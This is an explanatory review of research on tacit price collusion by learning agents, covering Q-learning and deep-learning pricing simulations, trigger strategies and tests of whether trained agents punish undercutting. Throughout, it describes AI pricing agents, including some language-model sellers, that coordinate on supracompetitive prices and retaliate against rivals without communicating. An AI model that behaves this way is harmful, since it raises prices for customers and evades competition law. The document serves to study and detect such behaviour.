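# Collusion by learning agents without communication: risks for markets and for AI safety

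## How sellers collude and how software learns to set prices

Algorithmic collusion is a possible side effect of letting software set prices. Rival sellers each use a program designed to maximize that seller's profit, and the programs settle on prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to and they exchange no messages. Pricing software is already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Some pricing programs only follow rules that a person wrote, while others learn. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) quotes a finding that 27% of the companies selling repricing tools describe their algorithms as self-learning.

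When Calvano and colleagues put learning programs into a simulated market, prices rose well above the competitive level. Economists still dispute whether such results show collusion or a failure to learn properly. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a competitive price is and what collusion involves besides a high price.

### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

In the simplest case, two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Customers buy a total of 1 − p units at price p, all from the cheaper seller. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this case as a benchmark. If both sellers charge 0.5, each sells 0.25 units and earns 0.125. A price of 0.5 is the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. But a seller that cuts its price to 0.49 takes every customer and nearly doubles its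 profit. Its rival has the same reason to go lower, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches cost, which is zero here. Zero is the Nash price, at which neither seller can gain in the current period by changing only its own price. Economists call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive.

Most of the research uses a gentler market, in which the products differ somewhat and a small price cut wins over only some of the customers. Seller i then sells

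$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and earns (p_i − c)q_i, where c is the cost of a unit. The number a measures how much buyers like the products, a₀ how attractive it is to buy nothing, and μ how different the products seem to buyers (a small μ makes them close substitutes, and competition fierce). The usual values are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1. For two sellers, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts the Nash price at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.93.

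Even sellers who compete as hard as they can charge 47% more than cost in this market, so a large margin is not a sign of collusion. The formula gives each seller a profit of about 0.22 per period at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. If one seller cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.93 to about 1.66, the most profitable undercut, it earns 0.41 per period for as long as its rival stays at 1.93, and the rival's profit falls to 0.20.

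To compare results across markets, researchers place average prices or average profits on a scale between the two benchmarks, with N for Nash and M for monopoly:

$$\text{price index}=\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}\qquad\qquad \text{profit index}=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Both indices are 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. If both sellers charge 1.70, the price index is 0.5 but the profit index is 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out towards the monopoly price. If both charge 2.50, the price index is above 2 but the profit index is about −0.55, because so many customers stop buying. Lee reports both measures because a negative profit index can result from either very low or very high prices.

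Small positive values are also somewhat suspect. Calvano and colleagues let their programs choose among only 15 evenly spaced prices, none of which was exactly the Nash price. Two sellers who simply chose the nearest price above it would have a profit index of about 0.12.

### Why repetition can hold prices up

In a single period both sellers want to undercut. Suppose that each can price high or low, and that a seller's profit is as follows:

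| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 5 | 1 |
| Seller prices low | 8 | 3 |

A seller that prices low earns 8 instead of 5 if its rival prices high, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival prices low. Pricing low is better either way, so both sellers do it and earn 3 each, though each would earn 5 if both priced high.

Things change if the same sellers meet period after period with no known end. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives a simple pricing rule that can then keep prices up: start high, stay high as long as everyone has done so, and go back to the competitive price for good once anyone has undercut. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Against a rival with this rule, a seller that stays high earns

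$$5+5\delta+5\delta^2+\dots=\frac{5}{1-\delta}$$

while a seller that undercuts earns 8 once and 3 in every period after that:

$$8+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=8+\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Undercutting is not profitable when the upper sum is at least as large as the lower one. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 5 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + 3δ, or 5 ≥ 8 − 5δ, and therefore δ ≥ 0.6. The undercutter gains 3 today and loses 2 in every later period, and those losses offset the gain only if the seller gives enough weight to future profits.

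The profit of 1 makes the threat believable, although it does not affect the threshold. Once a rival has gone low, a seller that stayed high would earn 1 instead of 3, so each seller carries out the punishment in its own interest. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) argue that retaliation can sustain a price only if sellers have this incentive to carry it out and the seller that strayed loses enough. A rival's reaction can be visible but still too small or too brief to keep prices high. Had the sellers in the example gone low for only one period before returning to high prices, the undercutter would have lost at most 2 against a gain of 3, so the punishment would not have deterred even the most patient seller. Two periods of low prices would deter only a seller with a δ of about 0.82 or more.

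For other markets the same steps give a threshold of (D − C)/(D − N), where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit when both price high and N the Nash profit. In the market with the 1.47 and 1.93 benchmarks the threshold is about 0.4, as Calvano and colleagues also report. Such thresholds are easy to meet. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate R per period, then δ = 1/(1 + R), as Ivaldi and colleagues explain, and a δ of 0.6 means 67% interest between price changes. Sellers who reprice every day face a far lower rate. Collusion is harder with more sellers. With n sellers of an identical product the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a third seller raises it from one half to two thirds.

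Pricing low in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at any discount factor, so none of this implies that prices will be high. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach. People can coordinate on one by talking to each other. Experiments are needed to find out whether programs that only try prices and record profits can do the same.

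### High prices that nobody enforces

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate to agree on prices. In tacit collusion, they do not communicate, but each keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to punish undercutting. Harrington defines collusion by this scheme of rewards and punishments, not by the high prices it produces. He gives the example of an industry that successfully lobbies the government for a price floor. Prices are then above the competitive level, but the sellers are not colluding because none of them is enforcing the high price on the others.

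Software can also produce high prices in more mundane ways. A program may apply a fixed mark-up whatever its rival charges, or it may never have discovered that a lower price would earn more. Prices are then high, but nobody enforces them. Courts care most about the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, because competition law generally requires an agreement. For the argument about learning programs, the distinction between tacit collusion and high prices without enforcement is more important, and it is much harder to see.

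Suppose that two programs follow the trigger rule from the example above, while two programs in another market price high regardless of what happens. All four earn 5 in every period. The price and profit indices are 1 in both markets, and observing the markets would not distinguish them, because nobody ever sets off the trigger rule. The difference appears only if someone undercuts. The undercutter earns 8 once and then 3 in every later period under the trigger rule, but 8 every time against a rival that always prices high. Researchers compute an outcome index from what sellers did, whereas enforcement concerns what they would do after a price cut that has not happened. Tran and Yu (2026) produced such a case with trained language models in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, where two pairs earned nearly equal profits but only one pair responded to a forced price cut.

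Customers pay the same in both markets, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Tran and Yu point out that breaking up a working system of threats is a different job from correcting programs that misread their market. The distinction may also affect how long high prices last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise, so only enforced high prices should worry an antitrust authority for long. That seems plausible but not certain. In the story that opens Harrington's paper, two managers who do not understand their pricing software keep it because profits went up. A manager whose profit has risen from 3 to 5 has little reason to check whether it could be 8.

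Studies of learning sellers therefore have to test separately whether prices are harmfully high, meaning clearly above the Nash price, and whether any agent enforces them by responding to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable.

### How a program learns a price

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For a pricing program, the actions are prices and the reward is profit. The program can learn without a model of demand or of how its rival behaves.

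Much of the research uses an old and simple variety called Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a cell for every combination of a situation s and an action a. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices that makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is the program's running estimate of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing as well as it can from then on. After each period the program revises the one cell it has just used:

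$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the term with "max" is the highest estimate in the table for that situation. The learning rate α sets how far one new result moves the old estimate. At α = 0 the table never changes, as *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes, and at α = 1 the latest result replaces the old estimate. Calvano and colleagues used values from 0.025 to 0.25. The discount factor δ has the same meaning as before. If it is zero, only current profit enters the table, so the estimates don't account for a rival's later punishment.

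The 5, 3, 8, 1 example shows how a rival's threat can affect the estimates in such a table. Suppose that α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, both sellers priced high last period, the estimate for undercutting is 45, and the table is already accurate for the situations that follow. The program undercuts and earns 8. If the rival follows the trigger rule, both price low from then on, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The bracket comes to 8 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, and the estimate falls from 45 to 44. Further trials lower it towards 35. Staying high is worth 50, so the program stops undercutting. If the rival always prices high instead, the program can earn 8 every period by undercutting. The bracket then comes to 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80, and the estimate rises. When economists write that a Q-learning seller "expects" punishment, they need only mean that its table contains a low estimate for undercutting.

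To get that number, the program has to try the price cut more than once. Exploration means trying actions that the learner does not expect to be best, in order to find out what they earn. The usual method is to pick a random price with probability ε and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt), so their programs choose at random at first and almost never do so by the end. The parameter β determines how quickly exploration fades. If it fades too soon, a program can get stuck at a high price because it has hardly tested the alternatives, rather than because of any threat from its rival.

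A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy, given enough exploration. Two Q-learners in one market have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing while the other learns. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether the programs settled into stable behavior and whether either could have done better. Learning is also slow. It typically took hundreds of thousands of periods or more in experiments by Calvano and colleagues, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* calls Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market. Q-learning is useful for research because a few parameters describe it completely. Once learning and exploration are turned off, the program follows a fixed list of which price to set after each pair of past prices, so an experimenter can force a price cut and observe the response.

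In this research, "without communication" means only that the programs have no channel for messages, so they cannot make promises or threats. But they can usually see each other's past prices. A Q-learner of the kind described above chooses its price based on the last prices, and the language-model sellers in Lee's experiment read a table of every seller's prices over the last 20 periods. Real sellers often have similar information. Calvano and colleagues mention that Amazon lets sellers retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. Tacit collusion could hardly work without this information, since a program cannot respond to an undercut it has no record of. A visible price can also serve partly as a message, as when a seller raises its price and waits for the others to follow.

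## Simulations in which Q-learning sellers raise prices

In an early experiment from 2008, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak let Q-learning programs choose how much to produce, rather than what price to charge, in a market where more output means a lower price. The programs produced less than the Nash quantity, so the price was higher, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. They also tried programs that had no memory of past play and maximized only current profit. Such programs cannot punish a rival, and the prospect of punishment cannot influence them, yet they restricted output even more, as Calvano and colleagues point out. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, also suspects that these high prices were spurious.

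In their own experiment, Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether prices still rise when collusion is impossible.

### The Calvano market

Two identical sellers compete in the market where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, in steps of about 0.04, so it can go slightly below the Nash price or slightly above the monopoly price. Each program uses the table described above, with 225 situations and 3,375 cells, and a discount factor of 0.95.

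The programs start with no knowledge of demand, but Calvano and colleagues fill each cell of their tables with the long-run profit that its price would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. In the main experiment, the learning rate is 0.15, and the probability that a program picks a random price after t periods is e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004. That probability is 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and less than 2% after a million. Random exploration alone brings a program to each cell about 20 times. A session ends when neither program's highest-valued price has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row.

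The profit index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, meaning that the sellers captured 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Nearly all sessions settled into a stable pattern. In 28% of them, both sellers charged the same constant price, and in 37%, each charged a different constant price. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

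To check whether this result depended on the learning rate and exploration speed, Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 combinations of the two. The profit index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 throughout. Session length varied much more, from about 400,000 periods when the programs explored little to several million when they explored a lot. The average was 850,000 at the midpoint of the range, with a learning rate of 0.125 and β = 0.00001.

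The programs settle partly because their exploration fades. Calvano and colleagues found that sessions settled only once exploration had nearly ended. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they kept exploring at a high enough rate. This limits the result, because a seller whose customers and costs keep changing has a reason to keep testing prices.

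Calvano and colleagues then ran the check that Waltman and Kaymak's programs had failed, and found that prices were high only when sellers had something to lose from a rival's later reaction. When they removed the programs' memory, the profit index fell to little more than the 0.12 that the coarse price list can produce by itself. The index fell to 0.16 when they kept the memory but lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the roughly 0.4 needed to sustain the monopoly price with a trigger rule.

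This is good evidence against a simple learning failure, but each change also affects how the programs learn. Without memory there is only one situation, so the table shrinks from 3,375 cells to 15 and the program gets far more practice with each price. When the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit index rose slightly again, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the factor's effect on the speed of learning.

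They also compared each program's final rule with the best reply to its rival. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have done better at the prices they had settled on, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. They concluded that the programs played almost optimally and that prices stayed high because the programs punished undercutting. Later researchers have used trained programs from the same market to dispute both conclusions.

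### More sellers and less stable markets

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time:

| Change to the main experiment | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost halved | 0.76 |
| Small random shifts in demand every period | 0.80 |
| Larger random shifts in demand every period | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
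| Identical products | above 0.77 |

Theory predicts the decline with three and four sellers, but part of it occurred because the programs had much less experience per cell. A third seller increases the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, but Calvano and colleagues did not change how quickly exploration fades. When they gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit index rose to about 0.75.

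According to a review quoted by Calvano and colleagues, people in older laboratory experiments often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Some newer experiments found more collusion in larger groups. Werner (2025) ran market experiments with people in the same environment he had used to simulate pricing algorithms. With two sellers, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three, algorithms weakened competition only if most of the sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. So the harm from adopting an algorithm depends on how many rivals use one and how good the people were at keeping prices up.

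The programs colluded surprisingly well when their costs differed, even though unequal costs are expected to make collusion harder, because sellers must agree on how to divide the gains as well as on how high to price. The less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the gain, which by itself lowers the total. Joint profit would be highest if the lower-cost seller sold more, but the programs cannot compensate each other for lost sales.

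Cooperation suffered most when a seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Both programs played best replies in fewer than 10% of sessions, and a sizable share of undercuts would have been profitable. Still, profits remained far above the Nash level, so customers were paying too much even though retaliation was often too weak to deter a price cut.

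Calvano and colleagues left out lasting changes in a single seller's costs. If a seller lowers its price because its supplies have become cheaper, its rival sees only the lower price and cannot tell whether the seller is responding to costs or trying to take customers. A program that retaliates against every cut would start pointless price wars, but one that tolerates cuts would encourage undercutting. Such cost changes are common in real markets, so they seem to matter more than the random shifts in demand, which affect both sellers at once and last only one period.

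### Sellers that move in turn

Rival firms seldom change their prices at the same moment. In Klein's simulation, the two sellers take turns, and each keeps its price for two periods while the other responds. Their products are identical, they have no costs, and the monopoly price is 0.5. The sellers choose among seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Each program bases its choice only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 cells.

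When sellers take turns setting prices, each is stuck with its choice for a while. A seller can then do better than stay forever at cost, the lowest sensible price. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that sellers may instead go through a cycle in which they undercut each other step by step until one gives up and jumps back to a high price. Klein uses the most competitive cycle of this kind as his benchmark. In that cycle, each seller earns about 0.061 per period, compared with 0.125 at the monopoly price. This benchmark is a stricter test than prices at cost, where profits would be zero.

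After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the benchmark and neither program could have earned more by changing only its own rule. In 241 of these runs, the programs were charging the monopoly price. With a low discount factor, the programs consistently learned to price competitively, which fits the result from the Calvano market.

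When the number of available prices rose to 25, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Prices mostly fell in small steps and occasionally jumped back up. Unlike in the theory of Maskin and Tirole, the same seller always made the costly jump, while the other waited for it and earned a profit close to the monopoly level or higher. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the outcome was no longer stable, because one seller had failed to find a better reply.

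Klein also notes that his programs did not outperform people in a laboratory version of this market. Two Q-learners can raise prices whether they set them at the same time or in turn, but in Klein's market the collusive equilibrium depended on the sellers having very few prices to choose from.

### The number of permitted prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the same issue in the Calvano market. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs for each of four price lists. The range of prices and the training time of two million periods stayed the same, and only the number of prices within the range changed. A program updates one cell per period, so the amount of practice per cell follows from the size of the table:

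| Permitted prices | Cells in the table | Updates per cell, on average | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The simulation with 15 prices replicates the result of Calvano and colleagues. If both sellers charge a price with an index of 0.64, the demand formula gives a profit index of 0.84, almost exactly the value they reported.

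The two teams got different results with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37, but Calvano and colleagues still found a profit index of 0.70. They ran each session until the programs had settled, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods. This may explain much of the gap, though the training procedures also differed in other ways.

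Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a finer list of prices weakens coordination because it spreads the same exploration over more situations. The numbers support this, but they also suggest that the programs with the longest lists had learned almost nothing. With 200 prices, a program's table has four times as many cells as the program makes updates, so at least three quarters of the cells are never updated. The standard deviation of the price index across pairs also fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to below 0.003 with 100 or 200. If the programs had learned to coordinate with their particular rivals, the pairs would be unlikely to all arrive at nearly the same price.

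The starting values are a likely explanation. In the method of Calvano and colleagues, an untrained program starts with the price that earns the most against a rival that sets prices at random. In this market that price is about 1.58, a price index of 0.23. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled their tables in the same way, the programs with 200 prices ended up roughly where they had started. The remaining 0.23 would then not be evidence of collusion, and the decline would not prove that longer price lists protect customers once programs have trained enough.

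Starting values can also push prices up. Calvano and colleagues tried filling the table with large numbers and switching random exploration off. Every price at first yields less than its value in the table, so the program tries the others in turn. The sellers ended up with almost the full monopoly profit, which would look like the most successful collusion of all if judged by the profit index alone. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the Calvano team later classed high prices that arise this way as spurious.

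A real shop can charge hundreds of different prices and has to watch more than one rival. A table with an entry for every combination of prices soon becomes too large to fill, so a practical program would need to learn in some other way.

### Learning with neural networks

Q-learning's table stores each estimate separately, so learning about a price of 1.70 does not change the estimates for 1.71. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned to similar prices. One such method, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the same long-run values as Q-learning. Another, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price and limits how much these probabilities can change in one update.

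*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares these stronger methods with table-based Q-learning in three two-seller markets, including one with the demand formula of the Calvano market. DQN and PPO generally settled closer to the Nash price than table-based Q-learning did, although many researchers had assumed that stronger methods would make collusion worse, since even a simple one had learned to collude. Prices above the Nash level were even less likely when a DQN seller faced a PPO seller, which matters because rival firms may well buy different software.

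The same experiments show weaknesses in Q-learning, the older method. Q-learners with a higher learning rate consistently earned more than slower ones, and Q-learners' prices varied considerably with the information they received about the past. When sellers that used deep reinforcement learning competed against trained Q-learners, they quickly earned more than the Q-learners did.

This last result seems to conflict with a claim by Calvano and colleagues, who write that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit their programs once training is over. The two findings can both be true, because a newcomer may earn more than its rival but less than it would have earned if both had kept prices high. To refute the claim, a study would have to show that the newcomer earns more than the trained partner it replaced.

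It is also too early to conclude that neural networks generally price competitively. They require many more design choices than a table, and Calvano and colleagues gave this as a reason to begin with Q-learning, because a result that depends on the number of layers or the shape of the network is hard to interpret economically. But the comparison does show that we can't infer that pricing software colludes just because Q-learning sellers do. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and Klein considers it unlikely that any firm relies on it alone.

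### Whether training takes too long

Even a firm that wanted to use Q-learning would have to wait 97 years for 850,000 periods to pass at one price change per hour, or about 19 months at one per minute. For much of that time, the program would be charging real customers random prices. No manager would accept this, and demand would be unlikely to stay the same for so long.

Calvano and colleagues reply that the programs can do harm before they finish learning. Random prices are on average above the Nash price, so profits are high at the start even though the programs have not yet learned anything. After correcting for this, they still found that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, modestly at first and then steadily. Faster algorithms could shorten the process further, but the evidence so far suggests that two candidates, DQN and PPO, also collude less than Q-learning,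 so we cannot assume that they would raise prices as much.

A better reply is that firms can train their programs before using them. AlphaGo, the program that defeated professional Go players, trained for weeks against copies of itself (self-play) before it faced a person. A pricing program could do the same in a simulated market. A whole session in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues takes only a few seconds of computing time, so on this view the number of periods hardly matters.

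As Calvano and colleagues explain, pricing differs from Go because high prices require two sellers to coordinate, which they can do in many ways. Go is a game of pure conflict, so a strong move remains strong against any opponent. A pricing program that has learned to return to a price of 1.78 after a disturbance may meet a rival that has learned to return to 1.85 by a different route. Offline training therefore helps only if the real rival and customers behave much like the simulated ones.

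When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The programs kept learning, and the index recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. This relearning still takes tens of thousands of periods, and it has to happen in the real market, at the firms' own expense. Ten thousand periods last about a week for sellers that reprice every minute and more than a year for those that reprice every hour. The objection that learning takes too long is therefore much weaker for automated sellers that change prices continually than for an ordinary shop, provided that both sellers keep learning and neither changes its software in the meantime.

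## Tests of whether high-priced agents punish undercutting

To test whether trained pricing programs punish undercutting, researchers can turn off learning, force one program to cut its price, and see what the other does. Investigators who suspect human firms of enforcing a high price usually have to wait until one undercuts. Calvano and colleagues based their case for collusion on the forced price cut, and most of the later dispute is about what its result means.

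### One forced price cut

The test, known as an impulse response, starts with two programs that have settled on their prices. For one period, the experimenter overrides one of them and sets the price that would earn it the most in that period alone. In the next period, the rival charges whatever its table lists for a situation with that lower price. The first program also returns to its own table, and the experimenter records both prices over time.

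When a pair has settled on 1.78, a common outcome, the most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.60. In the next period, the rival drops its price to about 1.54 on average, 13% below where it started, and the undercutter charges only slightly more. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Under the demand formula, the cut raises the undercutter's profit from 0.32 to 0.35 for one period. When both sellers charge 1.54, each earns only 0.25, so the undercutter loses more than twice what it gained in a single period of low prices.

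Calvano and colleagues found that the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Three other findings also led them to interpret the rival's response as punishment. First, the undercutter kept its price low in the second period even though its rival's last price was still high, which makes sense only if the rival is about to cut. Second, after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point should not first move further away. Third, across learning settings, the rival's first reaction was harsher where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

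The correlation is the weakest of these arguments. Sellers with high prices have more room to cut them, so their percentage cuts would tend to be larger whatever the cause.

The punishment is also mild. Prices stay well above the Nash level and recover gradually. No program learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration during training would keep triggering permanent punishment and trap both sellers at low prices.

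### Genuine and spurious collusion

Programs that no threat could influence can also end up charging high prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found Q-learners that settled on prices well above cost even though they had no memory or gave no weight to future profit. In response, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, called collusion genuine if programs keep prices high because a price cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are merely missing an opportunity to earn more.

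They suspected that the difference came from how the programs explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used inflated starting values to make the programs try different prices. This kind of exploration stops once the estimates match recent profits, so a program may never retry a price that did badly against an early version of its rival.

To test this, Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and that customers will buy for up to 2. They compared inflated starting values with random exploration:

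| Program | Random exploration | Inflated starting values |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost | well above cost |
| Memory, but only current profit counts | competitive | well above cost |
| Memory, and future profit counts heavily | over 80% of monopoly profit | high |

As in the main experiment, random exploration led to high prices only when the programs had memory and gave weight to future profit. Impulse-response tests found that these programs punished undercutting, but that programs with inflated starting values and either no memory or no weight on future profit did not. The same paper suggests that Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless programs restricted output because their exploration faded too quickly.

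These comparisons do not prove that the punishment is strong enough to keep prices high. The 2023 classification still relies on the impulse-response test for that.

### Price rises bring the same response

Epivent and Lambin reported in 2024 that Q-learners in the Calvano market react to a price rise much as they react to a price cut. But a seller that raises its price above its rival's needs no punishment, because it loses customers to that rival. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes such price rises as invitations to collude, which the programs punish.

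Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this with their 1,024 trained pairs. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and then both prices returned to their previous levels.

Calvano and colleagues reply in their 2023 paper that this is still genuine collusion, since classic trigger strategies also punish higher prices as well as lower ones. They admit that they find it puzzling that programs learn such a rule by trial and error. The reply is correct in theory, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the settled price. But responding the same way to higher and lower prices also fits a simpler explanation, that the two agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

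Once learning is turned off, the two agents' last prices determine their next ones. Each of the 225 possible price combinations therefore leads to exactly one next combination, and prices must eventually enter a loop. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced these paths for 1,024 pairs of agents. In 914 pairs, all 225 combinations led to the same loop, so prices had to return to it after any disturbance. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but they interpreted it as evidence that the agents reliably resume cooperation.

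Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers. Prices returned to their old level in 70% of trials, after 14 periods on average, compared with 99% and 5 periods for trained programs. A return to the old prices is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme.

A return to high prices from every situation is not evidence against punishment either. Suppose two sellers, who can each price high or low, both price low for one period whenever their last prices differed and price high otherwise. Prices then always return to high, but the low period is still a real punishment. It deters undercutting in any market where the undercutter loses more during that period than it gained from the cut. The relevant evidence is how much the undercutter loses before high prices return and whether it could avoid that loss.

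### A brief cut that loses and a longer plan that pays

In the impulse-response test, the undercutter cuts its price once and then returns to its learned rule, but a seller that wanted to cheat would not have to return to it. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, *Artificial Collusion* (2026), by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, showed that the rival can cut its price, both prices can recover, and the undercutter can lose money even when the two programs have no scheme of punishment. The programs also need not be in equilibrium, since some other deviation would have been profitable.

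The market with profits of 5, 3, 8 and 1 from the first section can illustrate this. Seller A prices low only after B has undercut it. Seller B prices low after any period in which the two charged different prices. Left alone, both price high and earn 5. If an experimenter forces A to price low in the first period, A's profits depend on what it does afterwards:

| Period | A returns to its rule | A stays low |
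|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, pricing high throughout is worth 50 to A. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old rule is worth 47.8, so an impulse-response test would show a successful punishment. But staying low is worth 56.3, because B returns to a high price every other period and A undercuts it each time.

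Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel concluded that a proper test has to check every deviation a seller could make on its own, and they did this for sellers with two prices. A seller with two prices and a one-period memory has only 16 possible rules. With 15 prices, the number of possible rules has 265 digits.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the best deviation without listing every possible one. If one program is frozen, the other has a fixed environment with 225 situations and known consequences. Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it, then gives the exact most profitable plan. They did this for all 2,048 programs and compared the result with the one-period price cut on the same frozen pairs.

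The one-period cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%), similar to the original experiment. On average, it gained 0.035 and then lost 0.208 through the rival's reaction. But the best plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. Only 124 programs were playing a best reply to their partner, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

If both sellers charge 1.78, undercutting a rival that never reacted would raise profit by only about 10%, which is less than the 17.5% gain. Some of the programs must therefore have been earning much less than half of the pair's profit, or must have had partners that a clever opponent could induce to charge even more.

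This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues' finding that their programs played almost optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only a single departure from the settled prices, after which the program resumed its own rule. If so, the two results are compatible, as in the example above. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy, which would also cover longer plans. If they computed that, the results conflict.

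Differences in training explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs for a fixed time and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they instead trained five pairs until the programs' rules were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell how common true equilibria are. Both teams have published their code, so someone could settle the question by running both calculations on the same trained programs.

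The programs probably missed these plans because they had hardly tried them. As exploration fades, a pair of programs almost always sets prices near its usual ones, and much of the rest of the table still holds starting values or estimates based on a few trials. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each program's estimates are right for the prices it encounters, and it never tests the ones that are wrong.

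### Comparing a market with its copy

Tran and Yu reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of Q-learner. They save the state of a running market and continue it in two copies with the same random draws, forcing a seller to deviate for one period in only one copy. Any later difference between the copies therefore comes from the deviation. Using two copies matters most for agents that behave partly at random, such as language models, and for traders whose information changes every period. A trained pair of Q-learners sets predictable prices anyway, so for them the second copy adds little to a before-and-after comparison.

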